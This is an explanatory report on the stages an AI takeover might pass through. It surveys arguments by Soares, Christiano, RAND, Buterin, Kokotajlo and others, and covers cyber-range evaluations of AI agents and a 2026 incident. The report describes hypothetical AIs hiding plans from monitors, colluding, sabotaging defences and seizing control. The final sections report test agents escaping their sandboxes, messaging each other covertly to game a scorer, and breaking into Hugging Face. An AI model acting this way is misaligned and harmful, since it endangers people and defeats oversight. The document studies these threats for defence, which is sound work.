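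If survival requires all of these, any one failure is fatal. But these are human failures, not routes an AI could take. In the burglary example, they are reasons the owner might never fit a lock, perhaps because he couldn't afford one or the locksmith was a fraud. A long list of such reasons makes an unlocked house likely, but it doesn't show how many ways the burglar could reach the silver.

A commenter who writes as titotal pointed out that Soares's argument treats the victory of an early rogue AI over humanity as nearly certain without stating this as a premise. Suppose each of the three items above has a 40% chance of going right, independently of the others. If a misaligned AI always wins, the chance of survival is 6% and the chance of ruin is 94%. If it wins only 32% of the time, the figure implied by Bentham's Bulldog's estimates, the chance of ruin falls to 30%.

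Soares did anticipate another objection, that he had committed the mirror image of the multiple-stage fallacy by multiplying correlated chances as if they were independent. He agreed that the chances are correlated, since a society able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the rest. In the example, perfect correlation would raise the chance of survival from 6% to 40%. He remained pessimistic because he thought humanity had too little of the general competence that links these problems, and he cited the American government's early ban on private COVID-19 tests.

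Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered titotal with reasons to expect the AI to win. He argued that evolution never selected human brains for science, and that the program AlphaGo Zero overtook 2,500 years of human thought about the game of Go in about 72 hours of playing against itself. He conceded that the Go result proves nothing about sciences that depend on physical data. His reasons concern how capable an AI could be. To conclude that it would take over, he also needs to argue that a sufficiently capable opponent will find a way to win.

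### The move nobody foresaw

Soares and Yudkowsky make that argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* compares a superhuman AI to Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any person. Nobody who plays against it can predict its moves, since that would take equal skill, but anybody can predict that it will win. As an AI gets smarter, they say, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will get what it wants.

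The book includes a detailed story in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and invents microscopic factories. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the story is meant only as an example, since nobody can know how events would go. Finding a weak link in Sable's plan therefore doesn't refute the book's argument, which is that an AI that saw the same weakness would do something else.

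The argument is hard to answer and equally hard to use, because nobody can count the stages of an unnamed route, estimate what it would require, or say whether a monitor would notice it. Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism may have had poor inputs, but a reader could halve one and see how the result changed. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called a similar appeal to abilities beyond human imagination a "rhetorical crutch". He was writing about AI that improves itself, but the complaint applies here too.

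The chess comparison also assumes more than skill. People are sure Stockfish will win because it has a long record of winning and both sides start with the same pieces. An engine that began with only its king and pawns would lose to a competent amateur, however well it played. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Jakub Kraus (2025) makes the related point that intelligence is not the same as power. He adds that inventing the microscopic factories might take even a superhuman AI a long time, and that by then billions of other capable AI agents might stand in its way.

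Any attack tree may leave out some routes, and defenders have probably missed more of them when the attacker is more capable. This justifies giving unforeseen routes some probability even though no one can name them. It doesn't show how much, because that depends on the starting position as well as on who is smarter.

In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities would still be a danger, because they could come to outnumber humans and control more resources. Claims about numbers and resources are easier to check than claims about unimaginable cleverness.

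### The single domain theorem

Otto Barten and Sammy Martin try to state the one-route case exactly in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025). They ask whether AI systems that obey their owners could protect people from AI systems trying to take over. They favour the "Swiss cheese" model of defence, in which several imperfect layers together stop what each would miss. Their "single domain theorem" describes how this defence could fail. If the attacker can win in just one domain, such as hacking, manipulating people, long-term planning or creating new technology, and winning there is sufficient for takeover, the whole defence is broken.

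To illustrate it, they give a hypothetical attack:

1. An AI escapes from the environment in which its developers are training it.
2. It persuades a person to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction.
3. It fires the weapon.
4. It threatens to fire again unless humanity obeys.

This is a chain of four stages across several domains, so an AI that was brilliant at persuasion but poor at everything else might never leave the training environment. If defenders had an independent 30% chance of stopping an AI at each stage, it would succeed 24% of the time, or 6% if the chance were 50%. Barten and Martin themselves say that defenders must interrupt this "relatively short sequence of events", which is the defence proposed in the kill-chain view.

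Under the theorem, an AI that wins in a domain sufficient for takeover will take over, which is true by definition. The dispute is over whether any such domain exists, since it would have to contain every stage of at least one complete route. The theorem's proponents suggest that making an extremely deadly biological weapon might qualify, though they admit that they don't know how strong an AI would have to be in a single domain. Yet their own list of biological defences includes screening DNA orders, watching for new pathogens and designing vaccines quickly, so defenders could act at several points even in this domain. An AI that had killed a great many people would also still have to establish its power over the survivors.

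The theorem is still useful as a warning about how to count layers of defence. Better network monitoring does nothing against an attack that never touches the network. If a country has ten defences and each covers a different route, an attacker faces only one of them on any given route.

In their longer example, the defenders succeed. An imaginary logistics AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests despite having a hidden aim of gaining control over the network it manages. It copies itself into other systems and exploits small flaws in warehouse equipment. One monitoring system detects unusual encrypted traffic, another detects unusual computer use, and people cut the AI off before it can do more. The ending is invented, so the story isn't evidence that such defences work. It does show that they would need monitors belonging to organisations the AI doesn't control, and people who act on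 the alerts.

In a comment on Barten and Martin's post, Seth Herd said he expects such measures to work against AGI but not against an AI that can plan and invent at a truly superhuman level, so they would provide only months or years of safety. Barten replied that there was no consensus and that people should take both outcomes into account.

### Defenders who must obey the law

Barten and Martin also argue that the law puts defenders at a disadvantage. An attacking AI could spread to hacked servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people. A defensive AI answers to people or companies that can be sued or prosecuted, so it would have to stay within the law. A private security firm may have few legal options outside its clients' computers. Police can act only once somebody breaks a law, and only on their own territory. An army can act abroad, but at the risk of war. If an AI could take over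 without breaking any law, for example by manipulation alone, no police force would have grounds to stop it.

The law can take away a defender's ability to act, one of the four conditions drawn from real intrusions, even when he has seen and understood the attack. But the law also helps him, because hacking and theft are crimes. An AI that commits them gives its victims a reason to complain and the police a reason to seize its servers. Barten and Martin grant that a defender may also have lawful access to money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities. They consider looser rules for defensive AI, but warn that these could themselves threaten citizens.

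### When AI already runs the building

All these attackers start outside and have to work their way in. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a 2023 talk to AI researchers, Paul Christiano described a world in which AI would not need to do most of that work, because people had deployed it very widely before anything went wrong.

| What a burglar would have to do | In Christiano's world |
|---|---|
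| Get inside | AI systems already run factories, data centres and most investment firms |
| Obtain weapons | AI systems would already be fighting any war |
| Avoid the guards | AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems |
| Avoid the police | AI systems do much of the law enforcement |

A single AI that misbehaved in this world would usually fail, because other AIs would oppose or report it. Christiano worries that the most capable systems might share the same fault because they had similar training. Each would behave well as long as it expected the others to stop it, but would join a takeover once it expected them to join too. He compares this to a human coup. A war or another shock that weakened human control could trigger the change. This would be an extreme common-cause failure, since the systems expected to report an attack would be the ones carrying it out.

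Christiano called his conclusions speculative, with chances in the "tens of percent", and said that AI would reach this position unless people deliberately changed how they deploy it. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could take over, but people have made sure the systems won't try. He also thought humans would probably have been all right if every system built with the methods of 2023 had turned on them at once.

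The best objection is that humans can see and refuse the access they grant. A company that puts an AI in charge of its warehouses signs a contract, whereas a burglar enters in secret. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. On this view, the stages in Christiano's story still exist but come earlier, when humans control every one, so any estimate of the danger must include the chance that humans let the AI through all of them.

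But those earlier stages give less protection than their visibility suggests. The warehouse owner sees lower costs, not a step towards takeover, and if he refuses, his competitor may accept. Sometimes an AI gains control gradually, with no contract to refuse. In one of Sotala's cases, an AI officially only advises a company, but it has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against its advice.

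### Losing power without an attack

In the case with the fewest stages, there is no attacker. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could permanently lose their influence even if no AI ever plotted against them. They say economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because these institutions need people. Workers' pay has made up around 60% of American national income for over a century, and workers spend that money on things they want. States need taxpayers, as well as police and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

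If AI does the work more cheaply, most income no longer goes to workers. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments that live on oil revenue. Companies that insist on human decisions lose to competitors that don't. A remedy such as state support for everyone who has lost a job can also make things worse, because citizens then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. All of this could happen even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked.

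*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent or defining event. People would have to manage it downstream, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure everyone's needs are met. Whether the result counts as AI takeover is debatable. Humans would have granted each piece of power, though perhaps nobody would have chosen to hand over all of it, or could take it back.

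Jedlička's main objection is that people would fight back. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes the decline worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. That is a little unfair, because they do discuss protest and revolt, and argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it. But this argument works only late in the process. While governments still need human soldiers and companies still need human workers, people who object can strike, vote and refuse orders. Much therefore depends on whether they object before their labour stops mattering. Jedlička shows that opposition is likely enough to include in any scenario, but his historical parallels can't show how often it would succeed.

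Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that might give people earlier notice, such as the AI share of national income, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Anyone could track these figures from year to year, but nobody yet knows what value should cause alarm, and the figures might rise while the economy is growing quickly.

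## Why might an AI takeover have to pass many stages?

The commenter titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who objected to Soares's argument, has also argued at greater length that conquering the world would be hard. One scenario titotal criticizes is Yudkowsky's lower bound on what a superhuman AI could do, in which mixing proteins in a beaker leads to microscopic factories. According to titotal, even this plan has four or five wildly difficult steps, only one of which is inventing the factories from scratch.

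titotal expects AGI to be capable but flawed. Every complex program has bugs and every human being has blind spots, so anyone who expects an AGI to have neither needs a very good reason. Developers will remove the flaws that hurt an AI at its job and leave many of the others. Bobby Fischer, the chess champion, believed in wild conspiracy theories, which did his chess no harm. An AI might likewise run a shipping company superbly and be hopelessly wrong about how armies behave.

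titotal also argues that intelligence can't replace experiment. Nobody could reliably guess a stranger's password at the first try from a record of their chats, however clever the guesser. Physicists have an exact equation for the behaviour of electrons, but solving it for even a few atoms would take an impossible amount of computer memory, so they use approximations and test them. titotal believes every plan for world domination will contain steps of this kind. An AI would then need time, equipment and several attempts, and people might notice. A step that an AI can complete by thinking gives them no such chance.

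Readers of the argument replied that companies will train AI to plan, persuade, manage organisations, defend networks and invent technology, much the same skills a takeover would need. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, whereas a person usually improves in a few areas at a time. This is a good answer to the point about flaws, because developers would be removing the very flaws that protect us, but a weaker one to the point about experiments.

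Another commenter thought that a rogue AI's absolute ability mattered less than its ability relative to everyone else, including other AIs. To win, it would have to be close to the best in all these areas at once, and specialised systems might beat it in each. titotal makes a similar point with the triathlon, whose winners are rarely champions at swimming, cycling or running alone. Both arguments assume that the specialised systems would work against the rogue AI.

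### What extinction would demand

RAND's May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is a more systematic attempt to list the obstacles. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, asked only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for one that would disprove it.

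| Route | What it would demand of the AI | What the team concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Control over the weapons, or deception of the people who control them | A cataclysm, but no plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Making and spreading diseases, then reaching communities that had isolated themselves | They could not rule out extinction |
| Geoengineering (deliberate change to the climate) | Manufacturing powerful greenhouse gases on a huge scale without anyone stopping it | A true extinction threat, though it was unclear what AI would contribute |

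The world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads could not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. Heating the planet enough to do so would take a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases, and an AI would have to hide their production from international monitoring.

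The team identified four things an AI would need, and argued that its project would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover what it is doing;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

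These requirements apply to all three routes, like the dog in the burglary example. An AI that can't survive without human maintainers gains nothing from finding a fourth or fifth way to kill them. But the dog could bark, and none of these requirements necessarily alerts anyone. Having an objective, for example, is a premise in the sense used earlier.

The team also considered combinations of routes. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's statement that a capable adversary "might choose to employ multiple methods together". One method could then finish what another left undone, so ruling out each route separately doesn't rule out a combination of them.

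The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, made the more basic objection that conquerors seldom kill everybody. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI that had gained control could take as long as it liked to do whatever it wanted next, including causing extinction. The group also saw no reason for a superhuman AI to limit itself to the three routes RAND chose.

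The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look easier than it was, because Germany also had an army there that could occupy the country. An AI would need some equivalent, whether robots or people willing to work for it. The objection still holds, because RAND studied extinction, while a takeover requires only power that humans can't take back. An AI seeking that power wouldn't need to hunt down the last survivors, which was the hardest stage in RAND's analysis.

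### Power, chips and repairs

Killing fewer people also helps an AI with RAND's fourth requirement, because it needs people to keep its computers running. AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and the chips come from long supply chains. If an AI disabled the people who do this work, its computers would soon stop. Proponents of this argument expect electricity grids to collapse within days, and machines that depend on modern industry to fail within weeks or months. RAND thought the same about a pandemic, in which the infrastructure that AI needs "would almost certainly shut down", as The Sociable quotes it.

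One reply is a thought experiment. Suppose everyone died tonight, leaving a single AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The panel might last thirty years. The robots could collect more chips and panels from empty houses, and each new set would run another copy of the AI. With nobody to stop it, the AI could spend decades learning to make chips by slow, simple methods that no company today would pay for.

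This shows that the AI could survive human extinction, but a lot depends on the starting conditions. The thought experiment assumes that such an AI fits on one chip, whereas the sceptics expect the first very powerful systems to need whole data centres, which scavenged solar panels could hardly power. It also assumes that good enough robots already exist and that no survivors break the panels. The robots may become the easiest of these conditions to meet. A separate RAND paper for policymakers warns that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving hostile AI.

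An AI could also wait for companies to gradually replace their maintenance crews with machines to save money. People would then have completed the self-maintenance stage for it, as in Christiano's picture of a world already full of AI. Alternatively, it could rule through people and leave them in their jobs. Stalin took control of the Soviet Union by using his office and making and breaking alliances, while workers kept the country running. An AI that did the same would depend on its subjects until it could replace them, and until then they could strike or sabotage the power supply.

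The logistics argument matters for defence because the AI would have to spend more time among people who could notice it. If a powerful AI can run only in a few large data centres, a copy that escapes to hacked home computers can't do much, so watching those data centres closely would cover many routes to takeover. If the same AI could run on a few ordinary computers, it could operate outside the data centres, where that monitoring would miss it.

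### Defenders with the same technology

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, the AI passes all of these stages. By 2030, governments trust an AI called Consensus-1, which runs a vast robot economy. It releases biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then activates them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

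In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who created the Ethereum blockchain, objected that the scenario gives the attacker godlike abilities while everyone else's defences stay about where they are, even though medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He did not dispute its account of how AI gets so powerful, although he expects slower progress. He asked what would happen if both sides had the new technology, and examined the attack in three parts.

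*Biological attack.* Buterin estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that detect infection immediately by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these make an 18-fold reduction, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a 20-fold reduction would stop it but a 10-fold reduction would not. Multiplying the three figures also assumes that the measures don't fail together.

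Sensors that constantly read the genetic material in the air would disrupt a different stage, because a disease could no longer spread around the world unnoticed. Buterin did not think people would come out of such a war well. He wanted an attack to have a high chance of at least partly failing, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose and might then decide not to try. Levi made the same argument about cautious terrorists.

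*Hacking.* An AI might instead switch the defences off. Buterin expects software to favour defenders in the end, because developers with strong AI can find the bugs before they release a program. People will keep writing careless code for unimportant things, but they can hold the systems that keep them alive to a higher standard. One piece of his evidence, a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, came from a survey by an AI research tool and deserves little weight. He admits that most leading security experts are less optimistic than he is. His conclusion agrees with the earlier arithmetic on Paddy and Brian if defenders have the same tools as attackers and somebody replaces the old software that nobody can fix.

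Finally, the AI might convince people that they need no defences. Buterin proposes giving each person a loyal AI that checks what they read, so that a superhuman persuader faces a person helped by an AI only slightly weaker than itself. A Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for scams and rumours is an early example. He concedes that getting everyone to use such tools in the time the scenario allows would be very hard, and thinks politicians, officials and key company staff should have them first.

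Buterin himself says these defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not dominate what people read and hear. Each condition guards against a common-cause failure. A country with excellent air filters, sensors and vaccines could lose them all at once if one company's AI operated everything.

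Buterin had made a broader claim in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that produces a podcast. He argued that one domain that favours attackers need not decide the whole contest, because domains that favour defenders can make up for it. Cannons made castles useless, but it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

This is nearly the opposite of Barten and Martin's single domain theorem, and which is right depends on the route the AI takes. A strong domain can compensate for a weak one only when the attacker has to pass through both. For example, secure computers help against a pathogen only if the AI must first hack a laboratory to get it made. Nuclear weapons also make the comparison with castles less comforting, since no country has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack.

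Buterin also described in the interview how the balance could fail. If every AI grows exponentially, a leader stays ahead by the same ratio. But if the growth rate itself rises, the ratio widens, and the first project to make a sudden leap might take over everything.

### Who would build the defences?

In Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the scenario's lead author accepted that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, and that slower AI progress would leave more room for it. He also thought a real attack would probably be messier than the clean strike in the scenario, which he and his colleagues had kept simple to save space. His main doubt was whether anyone with good intentions would be close enough behind to mount a defence.

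He thought a six-month lead was probably too much. If AI ability doubles every four months, a project six months behind has about a third of the leader's ability (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8). If it doubles every month, the gap is 64-fold. Tom Davidson replied in a comment on the post that an AI takeover would also need physical equipment that takes years to build and install, so six months shouldn't matter so much. They are discussing different stages. A short lead may decide who finds a software flaw first, but it matters less when both sides are waiting for factories.

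Kokotajlo's other answer removes a stage, whereas a lead of this kind only makes stages easier. He imagines the leading companies buying, absorbing or ruining their competitors during 2028, so that almost all advanced AI descends from two projects. An AI that would otherwise have had to overcome equally capable rivals then has none, and Buterin's second-strongest AI, which installs the sensors and filters, is on the same side as the strongest.

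Abram Demski, another commenter, pointed out that the AI systems planning the takeover would be the ones asked to invent the defences against it, and that they could fail to invent them or produce poor versions. Kokotajlo thought they could do this without giving themselves away, by running plenty of impressive safety projects and neglecting only those that would stop them. He thought people would not agree that the gaps were evidence of bad faith.

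Davidson proposed a way to check whether an AI is holding back ideas for defence. Staff could ask the AI for its fifty best ideas and ask human experts for theirs. A good idea that only the experts had thought of would be suspicious, and developers could then train the AI not to hold back. The check could work well against an AI only a little better than the experts, but it gets weaker as the AI's ideas pass beyond what they can judge. Davidson doubted that a company in a race would take the trouble.

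Sabotage makes many stages easier at once without removing any, which can be worse than removing one. Suppose an AI must pass six stages and has an independent 50% chance at each, so that it succeeds 1.6% of the time. Removing one stage doubles that to 3.1%. Raising its chance at all six stages to 60% triples it to 4.7%.

Having several independent companies develop AIs might not help either. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, expected that several superhuman AIs with bad goals would work together against humanity and share the gains. Demski noted that the AIs would have been trained similarly on similar data, which is a version of Christiano's worry. AIs that colluded would no longer need to defeat each other, but they would face a different stage, because they would have to reach an agreement without any of them informing on the rest.

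Davidson argued that one AI that preferred a deal with people could expose all the others, and that people can make binding promises through courts and contracts, while conspirators' promises to each other are less credible. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, answered that humans could neither check nor enforce a deal with a superhuman AI, which would break it once it no longer needed them. Finnveden favoured offering deals, but even if a large enough offer would prevent a takeover, he thought it less than 50% likely that people would make one. The chance of betrayal makes secret collusion a real hurdle, though a lower one if all the AIs want similar things and can see that humans have little to offer.

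Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, in which the defences work, and predicted that he would run into trouble. Someone must build the loyal assistants that resist persuasion, but nobody in the scenario has the skill until 2028, and by then the leading AI may be undermining whoever tries. The many-stage argument therefore applies to defenders too, since somebody has to invent each protection, pay for it, persuade people to install it and finish in time. Yudkowsky made the point by asking why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. A failed step is not always fatal for defenders, since half-installed air filters still slow a disease. But Kokotajlo had a harder test in mind, in which France has a power grid that no AI can hack but still has to face an army of robots built in the United States and China.

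### The stages most authors share

The writers on both sides describe different attacks, but nearly all of them assume some version of six stages.

| Stage | What the AI must do | Disputed or optional? |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Have a goal that leads it to seek power over humans | Disputed, and often a premise with no visible sign |
| Undetected planning | Prepare without people noticing and stopping it | Optional for an AI that people can no longer stop |
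| Access | Reach the systems, people or weapons it needs | Optional as an attack, since people may grant it |
| Resources | Obtain computing power, money, labour and equipment | Needed, but people may supply them |
| Disabling resistance | Prevent people from taking power back | Needed in some form; killing everyone is optional |
| Self-maintenance | Keep its power, chips and repairs going | Needed in the end, but the AI can postpone it |

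Motive is the most disputed stage. In the old picture, an AI pursues one fixed goal without limit, so it would almost automatically try to seize power. titotal thinks training is more likely to produce systems that do a reasonable job in a reasonable time, for which conquering the world would be absurd. RAND thought extinction would take deliberate intent. A human could also supply the goal, and gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending a takeover.

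The second stage lasts as long as the AI depends on people who could shut it down. titotal adds that monitoring the most likely plans may force an AI to choose a much harder one. titotal also says that if an AI waits too long, it may lose its chance to a newer one, which could tempt it to attempt a takeover too early and so produce a warning shot. Buterin's sensors would extend this stage into the attack itself, when the AI still needs a disease to go unnoticed.

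Access and resources overlap in practice, since an AI that runs a company has both. Writers disagree about how much an AI would have to gather secretly, and this is the longest part of the plan in both titotal's experiments and the logistics argument. An AI that already manages laboratories and factories could do some of the work under cover of its ordinary job, so fewer of its steps would look suspicious.

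Every version includes a stage of disabling resistance, but the writers mean very different things by it. RAND meant killing everyone, the Existential Risk Observatory meant a demonstration of force, and Buterin's super-persuader might do it by convincing people that there was nothing to resist.

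## How far do AI agents get in multi-stage attacks, and who notices?

Most authors include the same six stages, which they arrived at by argument because nobody has seen an AI attempt a takeover. But researchers can test one of the stages, access, by asking AI models to break into computer networks. Since 2023, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked how well models can hack. In 2026 AI agents also broke into real companies, where people had a chance to notice them.

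### Thirty-two steps without a defender

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test long attacks. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

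If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96% chance at each to finish three runs in ten (0.963³² ≈ 0.3). A later version of Mythos Preview reportedly finished six in ten, which would take about 98%, so about two more points of reliability at each step would double the completion rate.

By the same arithmetic, if a defender had an independent 5% chance of stopping the better model at each step, the model would finish 12% of the time instead of 60%. With a 10% chance, it would finish about 2% of the time.

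The steps were probably not equally hard, though. If they had been, a model that finished three runs in ten would have averaged about 12 steps in its failed runs. Mythos Preview averaged about 18 in its seven failed runs, so it seems to have passed the early steps fairly easily and had most of its trouble later.

This network had no security staff or defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say how it would do against a well-defended one. The model also failed on a second range, which simulates industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. These results show how well a model completes the stages of an attack when nobody is trying to stop it.

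### A better-protected network

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does secret commercial research. It has three separately administered networks, protected internal traffic, a special computer for administrators, and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. The designers gave each model a goal and administrator control of the research network, but did not plant a route for it to find.

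AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. That is impressive but doesn't prove the model always succeeds, since one with a true success rate of 80% would do as well about 7% of the time.

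The model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest took five hours, the figure some headlines reported. Intruders in Mandiant's investigations typically went unnoticed for 14 days, about twenty times as long as the median run, so an agent working at that pace could finish well before a typical victim found it. A team that investigated its alerts within a few hours would still have time to interrupt most runs.

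The range had no such team. The protective software ran by itself, and no person or AI system responded to what it found. Help Net Security lists several other ways in which the network was easier to attack than AISI intended or than a real one might be:

- A configuration error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers, so they could skip a stage.
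- AISI had to turn off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked the patches issued from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real employees.

Some of these simplifications may have made the attack harder. An attacker in a real company can trick employees and look for forgotten old equipment, but Zero Energy had neither. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design, said the design may be more secure than many live networks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he cautions that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor,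 not a ceiling" because the models might do better with larger budgets or better tools.

### Hundreds of agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents attacked a company that did have defenders. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The set included 198 tasks that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. Many agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for a way to cheat.

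*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were leaving one another messages on a shared server. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI let the three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two worked for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

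The agents completed the last phase of Lockheed Martin's chain, actions on objectives. OpenAI's technical report dates the first leak of confidential data from Hugging Face to early on 11 July, and the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's computers that afternoon. Within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They took passwords and keys for other internal services, and copied private source code and a private dataset of hacking tasks.

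One mistake at Hugging Face made the intrusion much easier. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT firm, a single shared account had mistakenly been given administrator rights on several groups of machines. This was a common-cause failure, because an attacker who obtained that account did not have to break into each group separately.

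Sharing information also helped the agents. Suppose an attack has seven stages and an agent working alone has a one in ten chance at each. It would complete the attack about once in ten million attempts. But if twenty agents share everything they find, the group passes a stage whenever at least one of them does, which happens 88% of the time. The group then completes all seven stages 40% of the time, assuming that the agents' results are independent and that a failure doesn't alert anyone.

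GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never solved Zero Energy, but one of its agents read protected data at Hugging Face with a credential it had found on the message board, so it did not have to obtain one itself.

### Alerts before and after the break-in

The agents' activity was visible well before July, and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs or failed to act on them.

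| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet through a server that supplied software to the sandboxes | An internal OpenAI team saw the messages and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of that server | An alert led OpenAI's responders to the tests, but they advised that stopping them was not necessary |
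| 4–5 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | A second alert led OpenAI to take it offline and rebuild it |
| 7–8 July | Found another way to the internet through the rebuilt server | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off network access |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe |
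| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | A third alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and discover its link to the Hugging Face attack |

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the responders had seen the activity and traced it to particular tests, but they let the tests continue. Of the four conditions that make a stage a real chance for defenders, only willingness to act was missing. The responders had also found that agents were using the server to communicate, but on 5 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not understand this.

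In the rebuild of 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed one route by withdrawing the shared password and blocking the faulty functions. Three attempts to reach the internet on 6 July failed, but about 35 hours after the first attempt, agents got through another way. Some of these agents came from a model that had trained while the earlier message board existed. Rebuilding the server didn't remove what the model had learned about using it, which may be why these agents looked for a new board so quickly.

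Hugging Face was quicker, but still took more than two days. The leak began early on a Saturday, and the agents' last recorded action came about 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut network access. Several of the company's systems had produced signals, but according to noze, nobody raised their priority or put them together while the attack was running.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI system that sorts security alerts found the attack, eventually recognising that several alerts were related. The company then changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

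Hugging Face's investigators then tried to study the records of more than 17,000 actions with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters, which could not distinguish investigators from attackers, blocked the material because it contained real attack code. Hugging Face had to run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines. The attacking agents had no such restriction because OpenAI had turned off the safeguards for its tests.

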